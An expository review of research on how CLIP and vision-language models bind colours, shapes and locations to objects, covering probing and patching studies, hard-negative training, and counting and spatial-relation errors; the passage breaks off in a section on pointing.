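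In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP on computer-generated scenes with two objects. CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then trained separate linear probes on the outputs of the image and text encoders to predict, for instance, the colour of the cube. The probes were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for captions, even for combinations of colour and shape that were not in the probes' training data.

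The paper compares these results with the 12% expected from guessing among eight colours. This baseline is too low, because a probe that detected both colours in the scene but not which object had which would be right about half the time. As a stricter control, the researchers trained encoders to recognise the attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for captions. CLIP's image result is well above its control, but its caption result is less striking than the comparison with guessing suggests.

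A further test showed that the information is usable. The researchers left both encoders unchanged and added one matrix A, so that the match between an image and a text became

match = f_image · (A f_text)

Training the linear map A with swapped captions as wrong answers raised accuracy on the same kind of scene from 58% to 95%. A linear map can't add information about which attribute belongs to which object, so both vectors must already have contained it, in forms that weren't aligned.

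Uselis and colleagues offer a likely reason. They found that CLIP's vector for a two-object scene is close to the sum of one vector for each object. When they subtracted one object's vector and added another's, the result behaved as if the scene had changed. But they found no simple rule that gives an object's vector from its colour and shape. They trained small networks to predict the vectors from these features and tested them on unseen combinations. Probes could read most of the individual features from the predicted image vectors but identified the objects less than 20% of the time. If CLIP's image and text encoders each learned combinations more or less case by case, their vectors for a new combination need not match. That would also explain why the fine-tuned CLIP in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* failed on new combinations. The linear fix doesn't contradict this, because its test didn't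 require new combinations.

In crowded scenes, compression also becomes a problem. Koishigarina and colleagues found that probe accuracy on CLIP's image vector fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) isolated this step in SigLIP, an image encoder trained similarly to CLIP. It kept the encoder fixed and changed only how the encoder's 729 patch vectors were combined before being passed to a small classifier.

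Each image had one small target, a circle or a triangle in one of three colours, among 10 to 50 distractors. The classifier had to name the target's colour and shape. For each image, the researchers made a second version in which the target swapped colour, shape or both with another object, leaving the list of features in the image the same. A method passed only if it was right on both versions. Guessing would succeed 2.8% of the time.

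| How the patch vectors are combined | Both versions right |
|---|---|
| The encoder's own summary vector | 3.2% |
| Plain average of all patches | 3.5% |
| "Foveated" probe: weighted average with learned attention | 93.5% |
| Average of the patches on the target only | 99.3% |

When the target appeared alone, every method was at least 99.6% accurate. Clutter causes failures mostly because averaging over patches dilutes the target's signal. If an edit to the target changes M of the N patches, the plain average moves by M/N of the typical change in those patches. Editing a target that covers four of the 729 patches therefore moves the average by about 0.5% of that change, while the distractors affect all the other patches. The foveated probe avoids this because it learns to put most of its weight on a few patches, although it isn't given the target's location.

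Dilution can obscure the shapes themselves, as well as which colour belongs to which shape. When all the shapes were black, colours could not be swapped, but the plain average still scored only 59%, compared with 94% for the foveated probe and 25% for guessing. This supports the concern that some visual search errors come from missing a shape among many others.

Michalkiewicz and colleagues also used photos with two objects of the same kind, and asked, for instance, about the colour of the animal above and the animal below. Both answers were correct about 4% of the time with the global vectors, 17% with the foveated probe, and 33% with an average over the right region. Selecting the region helps, but even perfect selection left most pairs of questions unsolved. Noisy labels and objects with several colours account for part of this. The results can't rule out that the encoder also loses some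 of the pairing between attributes and objects in real photos.

Huang and colleagues found less binding information in an image encoder's output when objects hid one another, and more when CLIP received higher-resolution images. On a set of coloured shapes, raising the resolution increased the binding information in CLIP's output from 48% to 56% of what was needed. Both results come from pooled vectors, so they don't separate the effect of the encoder from the effect of compressing its output.

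Models that answer questions about images usually keep all the patch vectors, so compression into one vector can't explain all attribute swaps. The language model in these systems has to find the right patches, and it may fail even when the image encoder has kept the pairing between attribute and object.

### Training on near misses

If ordinary captions don't require a model to bind, the natural remedy is to add swapped captions to its training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP this way and called the result NegCLIP. Koishigarina and colleagues compared NegCLIP with their linear fix, which was also trained on captions from the COCO photo collection.

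| Test | CLIP | NegCLIP | CLIP with a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 71% | 69% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped captions | 62% | 75% | 74% |

SugarCrepe is a later benchmark whose wrong captions are fluent and sensible, so a model can't easily reject them from the text alone. The linear map has about 262,000 parameters, yet its gains are similar to those of NegCLIP, which retrained 151 million. Most of the improvement on these two tests therefore doesn't require better encoders. Both methods still fall well short of BLIP's 88% on ARO.

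Chodavarapu (2026) applied the idea to models that answer in words in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* Each training question was about a photo and had three possible answers. One wrong answer was a near miss, such as "left of" instead of "right of", or the colour of another object in the photo. The questions covered spatial relations, colours, counting, and relations such as who is wearing what. The models were LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Idefics2-8B, all open and much smaller than the leading commercial models.

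The gains were clearest on spatial questions from CV-Bench, a separate benchmark. Chodavarapu asked every question twice, swapping the order of the two options, so that a preference for the first option couldn't raise the score above 50%.

| Training questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Idefics2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| All types | 60.8% | 85.9% | 69.8% |
| Spatial only | 64.5% | 87.1% | 68.7% |
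| All except spatial | 57.6% | 66.1% | 66.1% |

Most of the improvement depends on spatial training questions, so the models didn't learn a general binding skill. Training on all question types changed almost nothing on the colour questions, which are the closest to an attribute swap. LLaVA-1.5 went from 73.3% to 72.4%, and LLaVA-NeXT stayed at 79.0%. The spatial gains also didn't carry over well to true-or-false statements about spatial relations, where the best improvement was about 3 points, in LLaVA-NeXT alone.

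Some of the gains came from LLaVA-1.5 learning to guess better from the text. Chodavarapu replaced the photos with a plain grey image and asked the original benchmark's spatial questions again. Before training, LLaVA-1.5 scored 41.2% with the photos and 32.4% without them. After training, it scored 47.3% with them and 48.0% without them. LLaVA-NeXT's gains on the same questions did depend on the photos.

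The gains also extended to words that weren't answers in training. When Chodavarapu trained LLaVA-NeXT only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right", its accuracy on CV-Bench questions about "above" and "below" rose from 65.4% to 78.8%. That is about two-thirds of the gain from training on all the spatial questions.

The near misses may not have been necessary. On the original benchmark, LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3% after training on the correct answers alone and 51.5% after the full method, which also taught it to score the near misses lower. As a side effect, both kinds of training made the model say "yes" more often on the hardest version of a test that asks whether an object is in a photo. Half the objects in that test are present. The model answered "yes" 43% of the time before either kind of training, 59% after training on correct answers alone, and 62% after the full method.

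## How vision-language models use location to bind features

Assouel and colleagues found that a vision-language model locates an object, then uses that location to pick out the object's patches and look up its colour and shape. They call the model's internal code for the location a position ID.

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, covers only Qwen2-VL-7B, a model from 2024. The version published at ICLR 2026 covers seven open models from the Qwen and LLaVA families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

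### Finding the missing object

In the main task, the model receives an image of several coloured shapes and a caption that names all but one of them, such as "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a". The model must then name the remaining object, for instance a green triangle. Assouel and colleagues examined the residual stream at the last token of the caption.

They used images with six objects and applied principal component analysis to these vectors. Around layers 19 and 20 of the model's 28, the vectors clustered by the location of the missing object. In layers 23 to 27, they clustered by its colour and shape instead. This suggests that the model finds the location before the features, but not that it uses the location to find them.

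To test that, the researchers patched the outputs of individual attention heads at the last token. Suppose an image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right. The caption names the red square, so the next word should be "blue". The researchers copied a head's output from a run with the same caption but a different image, and they used two kinds of image:

- In the "swapped places" image, the circle is on the left and the square is on the right. The missing object is still the blue circle, but its location has changed.
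- In the "new object" image, the square stays on the left, but a green triangle replaces the circle. The location of the missing object is the same, but its features have changed.

| What the head's output contains | Answer after patching from "swapped places" | Answer after patching from "new object" |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the missing object | red | blue |
| Features of the missing object | blue | green |

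A head that carries the location "left" makes the model look at the left side of the original image, where it finds the red square. The paper measures the effect of each patch as

score = (new − original after patching) − (new − original before patching)

where "new" is the model's score for the answer the patch should produce and "original" is its score for the correct one. Averaged over 50 examples, the heads that responded to swapped places were mostly in layers 18 to 21. The paper calls these position ID heads. The heads that responded to the new object were mostly in layers 21 to 27, and the paper calls them feature retrieval heads. These attend mainly to the patches of the object that the model is about to describe.

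To identify the missing object, the model needs information about which objects the caption has already named. Assouel and colleagues therefore repeated the "swapped places" test, but patched at the word "red" in the caption instead of at the last token. If that word carries the location of the red square, the patch should make the model treat the right side of the image as already described, so that it selects the left side and outputs "red" again. Heads in layers 15 to 17 had this effect (layers 12 to 16 in the published version). They attend from the words for an object to its patches in the image.

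The model therefore uses the features in the caption to find the locations of the named objects, identifies the remaining location, and retrieves the features there.

### Exchanging two locations

If the feature retrieval heads search by location, the position IDs should be in the attention keys of the image patches. Assouel and colleagues tested this with four objects in a 2×2 grid, each with its own colour and shape, and asked for the colour of one of them by naming its shape. For locations A and B, they averaged the difference between the keys over many images:

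D = average of (key at B − key at A)

They then added D to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from the keys of the object at B, just as Feng and Steinhardt exchanged binding IDs in text.

The model still searches for location A, but now the patches of the object at B match. When the researchers made the exchange in layers 21 to 28, the model output the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of locations. The exchange had much less effect when they made it in all layers at once, or in the layers before 21, where the model isn't yet retrieving features.

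Position IDs also have an order. When asked to list the objects in a 2×2 grid, the model always started at the upper left and went row by row. When the researchers swapped the position IDs of the upper left object and another object, the model always listed the other object first. In this respect, position IDs resemble the order IDs that language models use for lists. The order was less strict when the objects weren't in a regular grid.

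In the Qwen models, the IDs mostly record an object's place relative to the other objects, not its place in the image. An object in the centre of the image can be the lower-right object in one group of four and the upper-left object in another, and its position ID changes accordingly. This reliance on relative position was weaker in the LLaVA models.

The published version also tested images of coloured animals in realistic scenes. Exchanging position IDs made each of the seven models name the other animal's colour more than 79% of the time, at the best of many settings tried. Exchanging keys in a similar way in images of shapes worked well in the six models tested.

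A later blog post, *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"* (2026), partly reproduced these results. The three stages appeared in the expected order in most models, but exchanging keys worked less well than in the paper. To limit costs, the reproduction used only one example per condition to identify the relevant heads. Using 36 examples for one LLaVA model didn't help, and other implementation details could also explain the difference.

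### When objects share features

Position IDs could explain why models make more mistakes when objects share colours and shapes. Assouel and colleagues compared grids with high and low feature overlap. The high-overlap 3×3 grids contained every combination of three colours and three shapes, while each object in the low-overlap 3×3 grids had a unique colour and a unique shape. The 4×4 grids followed the same pattern, except that some features repeated in the low-overlap version because it had only nine colours and nine shapes for 16 objects.

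Location was harder to detect in the model's vectors when overlap was high, both at the words for the named objects and at the last token. To find out whether this caused the errors, the researchers took the high-overlap images and replaced the vector at the last token in layer 18. The new vector was an average over low-overlap images in which the missing object was in the same place. Accuracy in Qwen2-VL-7B changed as follows:

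| Grid | Low overlap | High overlap | High overlap with the replaced vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4×4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Replacing the position IDs with cleaner ones recovered about half of the accuracy lost to overlap, which is causal evidence that weak position IDs produce some of the errors. But the replacement also gives the model the right location, and the model still failed on 30% of the 4×4 grids. Crowding accounts for part of these remaining failures, since the model failed on 21% of the 4×4 grids even when overlap was low.

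The experiment doesn't distinguish between several possible causes of the unrecovered half. The position IDs on the image patches may also be weak, so a search for the right location finds the wrong object. The patches may mix features from neighbouring objects. The replacement may also be incomplete, because position ID heads in layers 19 to 21 can still add a poor location estimate after the change in layer 18.

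It also doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made. A high-overlap grid contains every combination of the colours and shapes, so any wrong answer made from them describes an object the caption has already named. The model may have combined the features of two objects, or looked up the wrong location and described the object there correctly.

In the published version, the researchers replaced only the outputs of the position ID heads, and did so in four other models:

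| Model | Low overlap | High overlap | High overlap with replaced outputs | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

The effect appears in every model, but its size varies widely. Assouel and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5-7B gained least because its position IDs are imprecise even when overlap is low. In the blog's reproduction on 3×3 grids, the effect ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 7.7. The Qwen models in that reproduction already scored at least 93% with high overlap, so they had little room to improve.

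It isn't certain why overlap weakens position IDs, but the published version points to interference when the model looks for the objects in the caption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search for "red square" gives a patch an attention score of 4 if both features match, 2 if one matches and 0 if neither does. In a 3×3 grid without overlap, the correct object receives 87% of the attention. With high overlap, two other objects are red and two others are square, so the correct object receives only 62%. The model then retrieves a blend of several locations, which makes it harder to tell which object is left over.

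### Where the location signal comes from

These experiments show how the model uses location, but not which part of the system produces the location signal. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) traced that signal in five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The models saw images of three objects in a row or column and answered questions such as what colour the square to the left of the green square was.

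They first trained linear probes to classify an object's position as left, middle or right from the patch vectors that the image encoder passes to the language model. The probes were trained only on patches that contained objects, and they were almost perfect on new images. Unexpectedly, they also classified the empty background consistently. They labeled the patches above and below the left square "left", and did the same for the other positions, which divided the image into vertical strips.

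To check that the model uses this signal, Cui and colleagues swapped left and right in the patch vectors while keeping the colours in place. They took the replacement vectors from an image in which the outer squares were swapped, so the red square on the left received the vectors of a red square on the right. Swapping only the patches on the squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping the whole strips made the model name the colour on the opposite side. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the strip swap worked on the encoder's output and in the language model up to about layer 24.

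The strips may be a by-product of how the encoder represents position. Gemma 3's encoder adds a position code to every patch at the start, and the strips are there from the beginning. Qwen2-VL's encoder uses position only inside attention, and the strips form over its first five to ten layers.

Cui and colleagues then removed the encoder's signal by replacing each square's patches with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the middle of an image, and the background with that of an empty image. Accuracy on the squares task fell from 100% to 60% in Qwen2-VL-7B and from 98% to 57% in Gemma-3-4B, where guessing gives 33%. The models had therefore lost their main source of information about order, but not all of it.

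With the encoder's signal removed, exchanging only the patches on the squares did change the answer in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen2-VL-7B. The language model must have built its own ordering signal there, possibly from the patches' positions in the input sequence. Cui and colleagues describe this signal as a backup for the encoder's. It mostly records relative order, while the encoder's signal also records absolute position.

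Pixtral-12B is an exception. Its language model seems to build the signal with little help from the encoder. Pixtral scored 55% to 63% on the three synthetic tasks, which the other four models solved almost perfectly. It may have done worse because it relies on the weaker mechanism.

### A test on photographs

If the encoder's signal matters in ordinary photographs, strengthening it should correct some errors. Cui and colleagues used photos from COCO and asked questions such as whether a dog was to the left or right of a newspaper. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the options, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

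They added the directions found by the probes to every patch:

new patch vector = old patch vector + α × (probe direction)

where α sets the strength. They did this for all the probe directions at once, so they didn't have to know where the objects were or what the right answer was. The main results are for the two models with the most errors.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the change | 52.7% | 60.0% |
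| Errors corrected, best strength chosen for each question | 40.2% | 54.5% |
| Errors corrected, one strength for all questions | 26.8% | 42.6% |
| Errors corrected by random directions, one strength | 7.7% | 13.1% |

The row with a separate strength for each question shows an upper limit, because choosing the strength this way requires knowing which answer is right. When the researchers chose the strength on some of the errors and tested it on others, they corrected 22% to 38%, compared with 0% to 19% for random directions. These tests used only 21 to 41 errors each.

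The change also makes some correct answers wrong. Applying it at a single strength to all 440 questions raised accuracy from 60.0% to 70.9% in Qwen2-VL-2B, but only from 52.7% to 53.6% in Gemma-3-4B. In Gemma, it corrected 23% of the errors but made 19% of the correct answers wrong. At the same strength, accuracy on seven tests of other visual abilities fell by up to 5 points.

Asking the models to reason in writing raised accuracy to 75.2% in Qwen2-VL-2B but lowered it to 46.4% in Gemma. Gemma often described the scene correctly and then attached the relation to the wrong object. In one case it wrote that the giraffe was above the bird and answered "above", although the question was about the bird.

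Random directions did much worse, which supports the claim that models use the same directions in natural images. It is less clear why the method works. As the paper describes it, every patch receives the same addition, so the method can't add information about where each object is and must instead change how later layers use the information already there. The questions are also easy for newer or larger models. Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B answered 96% and 99% of them correctly without the addition.

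### Do the two accounts agree?

When Cui and colleagues patched the last token in Qwen2-VL-7B, layers 20 to 22 carried the answer's location and layers after 22 carried its colour. Assouel and colleagues found a similar sequence in the same model with a different task. One study traces how the language model uses a location, and the other traces where the location comes from.

The two studies differ on which patches matter. Assouel and colleagues could redirect the model by changing only the keys on the objects, but Cui and colleagues had to change whole strips unless they had first removed the encoder's signal. Differences in the questions may explain part of this. A question about the colour of the triangle names the object, so the model only has to retrieve its colour. To find the square to the left of another, the model has to work out the layout, and the background can help with that.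 But Cui and colleagues also patched the squares in late layers, where the model should already be retrieving the colour, and still found no reliable change. Neither group ran the other's test, so the disagreement isn't fully resolved.

The two studies also examined different errors. Assouel and colleagues changed position IDs in scenes where objects shared colours and shapes. Cui and colleagues corrected answers about where objects are, and didn't vary how much the objects' features overlapped. Their results make the image encoder a plausible source of weak position IDs, but don't show that shared features weaken the encoder's signal.

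### Codes shared by images and words

A model that answers questions about an image also has to connect words in the question with objects in the image. In *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025) tested whether binding IDs make this connection, using a synthetic task in which a model has to match 3D objects in an image with descriptions in the text. They found that an object's image tokens and the words that refer to it share a binding ID that differs for each object.

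Partitions and labels added to an image are known to improve accuracy. In *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) found that these marks also lead models to form shared identifiers, in both the visual and the textual vectors, that tie objects to their part of the image.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found that models add an object's location to the word for it. They placed many different objects in each cell of a 4×4 grid and recorded the vector at the object's name in the question. The location code, which they call a spatial ID, is

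spatial ID for cell (i, j) = average over objects of (vector with the object in that cell − that object's average vector over all cells)

This code appears at the object's name, which agrees with the finding that the words in a caption carry the locations of the objects they name. Kang and colleagues then changed these codes in 11 models while asking left-right questions about objects in COCO photos. In the median model, replacing the code with the one for the opposite side reversed the preferred answer about 64% of the time, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length.

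Kang and colleagues also used spatial IDs to look for the source of errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. In both models, wrong answers tended to occur with wrong spatial IDs, so the location was often already wrong before the model reasoned about it in words. They then blurred either the object in question or other parts of the photo. When LLaVA answered wrongly, its answers depended more on other parts of the photo, which suggests that its image encoder had failed to find the object. Llama showed no such difference, so its errors probably arise later, when it transfers the location from the image to the word. Kang and colleagues call these conclusions preliminary, and some errors in both models may have other causes.

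## Errors in counting and spatial relations

Vision-language models often miscount objects and confuse left with right. Faulty binding can cause both mistakes, but so can other problems. A model may fail to detect a thin line, or answer that a dog has four legs because dogs usually do, regardless of what the image shows. A low score on a counting test is therefore weak evidence of a binding problem unless the test rules out these other causes.

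### What counting and "left of" require

To count the circles in an image, a model has to include each one exactly once. In effect, it must bind a temporary attribute, "counted" or "not yet counted", to each circle. If the circles look the same, only their locations distinguish them. Counting the red squares in a mixed scene also requires binding colours to shapes, because a model that mispairs them may include a blue square or leave out a red one.

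Counting more objects requires more bindings, which gives more chances for a mistake. If a model handles each object correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, and any mistake makes the total wrong, it will be right 77% of the time with 5 objects, 60% with 10 and 36% with 20. However, a decline in accuracy does not by itself show that binding errors are the cause. A model that estimates the number at a glance, without separating the objects, would also do worse on larger numbers, since 20 objects look more like 19 than 5 look like 4.

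In "The dog is to the left of the newspaper", the dog is the object being located and the newspaper is the reference. The model has to bind each object to a location and to one of these roles. If it swaps the roles, it will place the newspaper to the left of the dog, even if it has both locations right. Gemma-3-4B seems to have done this in the example with the giraffe and the bird. But a model that bound the objects to the wrong locations would give the same answer, so accuracy alone doesn't show which error occurred.

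### Other causes and how to test for them

Each possible cause predicts a different pattern of errors and a different remedy.

| Possible cause | Errors to expect | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty binding | The model attaches a feature, place or role to the wrong object, especially when objects are alike | Handling one object at a time |
| Low image resolution | The model misses small or thin details, even on a single object | A larger image |
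| Learned expectations | The answers match what is usual, not what the image shows | Hiding whatever makes the subject recognisable |
| Poor use of the image | The model answers wrongly although its internal vectors contain the right information | Strengthening its attention to the image or its position signals |
| Too few relevant captions in training | The model does badly on rare types of question or rare numbers | Training on those questions or numbers |

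Some remedies address more than one cause of error, so an improvement doesn't identify the cause. Moving objects apart, for instance, should help both a model that confuses neighbouring objects and one that encodes the image too coarsely. Extra training also leaves the cause unclear. Training on Chodavarapu's spatial questions greatly improved LLaVA-NeXT-7B, so its original training had lacked something, but that could have been a binding skill or just practice with words such as "left".

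### Simple shapes close together

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four commercial models from 2024 on seven tasks that a young child could do. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table lists counting overlapping circles and counting overlapping pentagons separately.

| Task | Guessing | Average of the four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
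|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often two lines cross | 33% | 57% | 75% |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50% | 87% | 91% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| Count nested squares | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
| Count the paths between two stations on a map | 33% | 49% | 58% |

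Not all of these tasks require binding. To tell whether two circles touch, a model needs to detect a small gap, but it doesn't have to attach an attribute to one circle rather than the other. Identifying the circled letter in a word is closer to binding. The models could read the word and recognise the circle, but they often named a letter next to the circled one.

Adding spaces between the letters reduced these errors. With three extra spaces, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 95% accuracy. In its 40 remaining mistakes, it named a neighbouring letter 12 times, read the circle as part of the letter 13 times (giving "@" for "a"), and mistook "q" for "g" 15 times.

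Models seem to miscount overlapping circles because they have learned to expect five. All four models counted five circles correctly at least 83% of the time, but with six, accuracy fell to nearly zero for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One more circle can't make binding that much harder. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted images with more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time, probably because the images resembled the Olympic logo. Moving the circles apart raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 66% to 100%, but Gemini still had trouble with more than six shapes.

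GPT-4o counted the rows and columns correctly in 26% of empty grids and in 53% of grids with a random word in each cell. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that tables with text are more familiar to the models. The words also distinguish otherwise identical cells, which could help a model keep track of the cells it has counted.

The models did about as well at three different image sizes, so low resolution explains little of their trouble with lines and circles. Linear probes trained on the image encoders of two small open models were at least 99.47% accurate at counting line crossings and at telling whether circles touched or overlapped. The models scored only 33% and 38% on the lines, and 73% and 84% on the circles. The encoders had preserved the relevant details, but the language models didn't turn them into correct answers.

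Later scores on these tasks are available mainly for smaller models. Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a web page that collects results, lists scores of 61.9 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 40.2 for GPT-5 Nano as of April 2026. The four commercial models of 2024 averaged 58, so a small open model now does about as well as they did.

*Blind-Spots-Bench* (July 2026) includes stronger models. On the group of tasks where Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66%, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.5 scored 56%, up from 42% for GPT-5. On the other two groups, both newer models scored between 82% and 85%. The benchmark covers much more than counting and spatial relations, so these scores don't show how many of the errors involve binding. The leading systems of late 2026 are newer than these models and may do better.

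### A dog with five legs

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested vision language models' learned expectations by altering pictures of familiar things. They gave 23 birds a third leg and 68 mammals a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and added or removed stars on national flags. They then asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from 2025, neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

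All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but their accuracy on the altered ones averaged 17% across seven kinds of image. Of their answers about the altered pictures, 76% would have been right for the unaltered versions. For animals, accuracy was 2%, and 94% of the wrong answers gave the usual number of legs. GPT-5 and Grok 4, which came out later in 2025, showed a similar bias.

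Binding can't explain such a large drop, because a fifth leg adds only one object to the count. If a model handles each object correctly 95% of the time, as in the earlier example, a fifth object lowers its accuracy only from 81% to 77%. The perfect scores on ordinary animals probably don't show that models count well, since a model that recognises a dog can answer "four" without counting its legs.

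Image resolution had little effect on these results. To find out where the information was lost, Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the image encoder of LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model. The probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The full model scored 50%, the same as guessing, and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals.

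The control images showed four or five plain rectangles, which don't usually come in any particular number. The probe scored 99% and the model scored 66%. Learned expectations therefore account for part of the failure, but this model couldn't count rectangles reliably either.

The same was true of the five commercial models. Removing the background, for instance by cropping an animal picture to the legs, raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and reduced the share of answers that matched the expected number from 76% to 35%.

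One of the seven kinds of image could involve misbinding. It shows a grid of cells with dots or tally marks, whose number grows from the edges towards the centre, except in one cell. When asked about that cell, the models were right 22% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers gave the number that the pattern predicts. Vo and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the overall pattern, which the models can't have memorised because the researchers invented it. But some neighbouring cells also contain the predicted number, so a model that read the wrong cell would often give the same wrong answer.

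*CounterCount* (2026) also uses this kind of conflict to test models, with images in which the number of an object's parts, such as ears or wheels, differs from the typical number.

### Why models confuse left and right

Some small models, such as Qwen3-VL-8B, now make few errors on simple questions about the positions of two objects in a photo. In the weaker models that Kang and colleagues studied, some errors seem to arise when the model locates the object and others when it transfers the location to the word.

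Alternatively, the location may reach the language model but be too weak to influence it. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) proposes that the vectors for image patches are so large that they overwhelm the position signals in attention. If, to use invented numbers, a patch's content contributed 100 to an attention score and its position contributed 1, moving the object would hardly change the score. Normalising the lengths of the vectors improved spatial reasoning, and the models still understood what the images showed. This fits the idea that models underuse information they already have. It is also compatible with a binding problem, because a model that looks up features through position IDs needs a clear position signal.

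*Attention in Space* (2026) looks for attention heads that handle spatial tasks. It introduces a benchmark, CogVSR, that breaks spatial questions down into functions such as perceiving where things are and reasoning about how they relate. In several model families, few heads specialised in these functions. Switching those heads off lowered accuracy, and strengthening them raised it without retraining.

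The result shows that the heads matter, but not whether the original errors came from wrong locations or swapped roles. To identify swapped roles, researchers would have to show that a model represented both locations correctly when it gave the wrong answer.

### Drawing lines across the image

If models misbind because they process too many objects at once, dividing an image into smaller parts should help. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) drew three horizontal lines across each image and numbered the four bands from top to bottom. For most tasks, they also told the model to use the lines to scan the image in order. The method needs only one query and no retraining.

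The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The synthetic images used for the table are flat scenes of coloured shapes or letters, with 20 to 50 objects for visual search and 10 to 20 for counting. Each cell gives the score without the lines and added instruction, then the score with them.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
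|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual search | 0.48 → 0.73 | 0.34 → 0.66 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.30 → 0.40 |
| Counting | 12.0% → 38.8% | 8.5% → 10.7% | 6.3% → 19.1% | 5.8% → 40.8% |
| Counting in photos | 29.8% → 35.7% | 2.1% → 6.4% | 29.2% → 31.7% | 18.9% → 17.3% |
| Spatial relations | 43.0% → 52.5% | 34.2% → 36.3% | 29.5% → 27.5% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
| Spatial relations in photos | 69.4% → 77.4% | 37.4% → 46.2% | 58.7% → 66.8% | 80.1% → 77.0% |

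On the synthetic images, GPT-4o gained 25.0 points in visual search, 26.8 in counting and 9.5 in spatial relations. The search score isn't ordinary accuracy. It is the harmonic mean of V, the accuracy when the target is present, and I, the accuracy when it is absent:

score = 2VI / (V + I)

A model that always answers "no" scores 0, although it is correct on half the images. If a model finds 30% of the targets and is correct 95% of the time when no target is present, its accuracy is 62.5% but its score is only 0.46.

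Izadi and colleagues also tried leaving the image unchanged and adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. GPT-4o did worse on all four kinds of task this way than it did with the lines. They also asked GPT-4o to divide an image into four horizontal sections and list the objects in each. Its lists were more accurate when the image included the lines.

They also tried different marks with GPT-4o on a set of flat scenes:

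| Marks on the image | Counting | Visual search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 0.48 |
| Horizontal lines with numbered bands | 31.6% | 0.73 |
| Horizontal lines without numbers | 19.1% | 0.70 |
| Vertical lines | 16.7% | 0.76 |
| Grid | 17.4% | 0.72 |

Each of these divisions helped with visual search, as we would expect if objects interfere with one another less in smaller groups. Counting improved very little unless the bands were numbered. The numbers may help the model record which bands it has finished, which would support the idea that it otherwise keeps no reliable record of the objects it has counted.

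But some of the gains in counting may come from a shortcut. With the lines, Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted correctly in 45% of scenes with 12 objects, 59% with 16 and 77% with 20, but only 13% with 14 and 10% with 18. The three high scores are for multiples of four, the number of bands. The model may have treated every band as holding the same number of objects, although this wouldn't explain its 41% accuracy on scenes with 10. GPT-4o's scores show no such pattern.

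The gains in spatial relations are weak evidence that scanning in order helps, because the prompt for that task contained no instruction to scan, only a statement that grid lines would help the model compare the objects. The lines could have made each object easier to locate by providing fixed reference points.

### Pointing at one object at a time

Haputhanthri and colleagues studied pointing, a more direct form of serial processing in which a model writes down the coordinates of each object before it answers. To count six shapes, for example, it writes six pairs of coordinates, each followed by a shape and a colour, and then gives the total.

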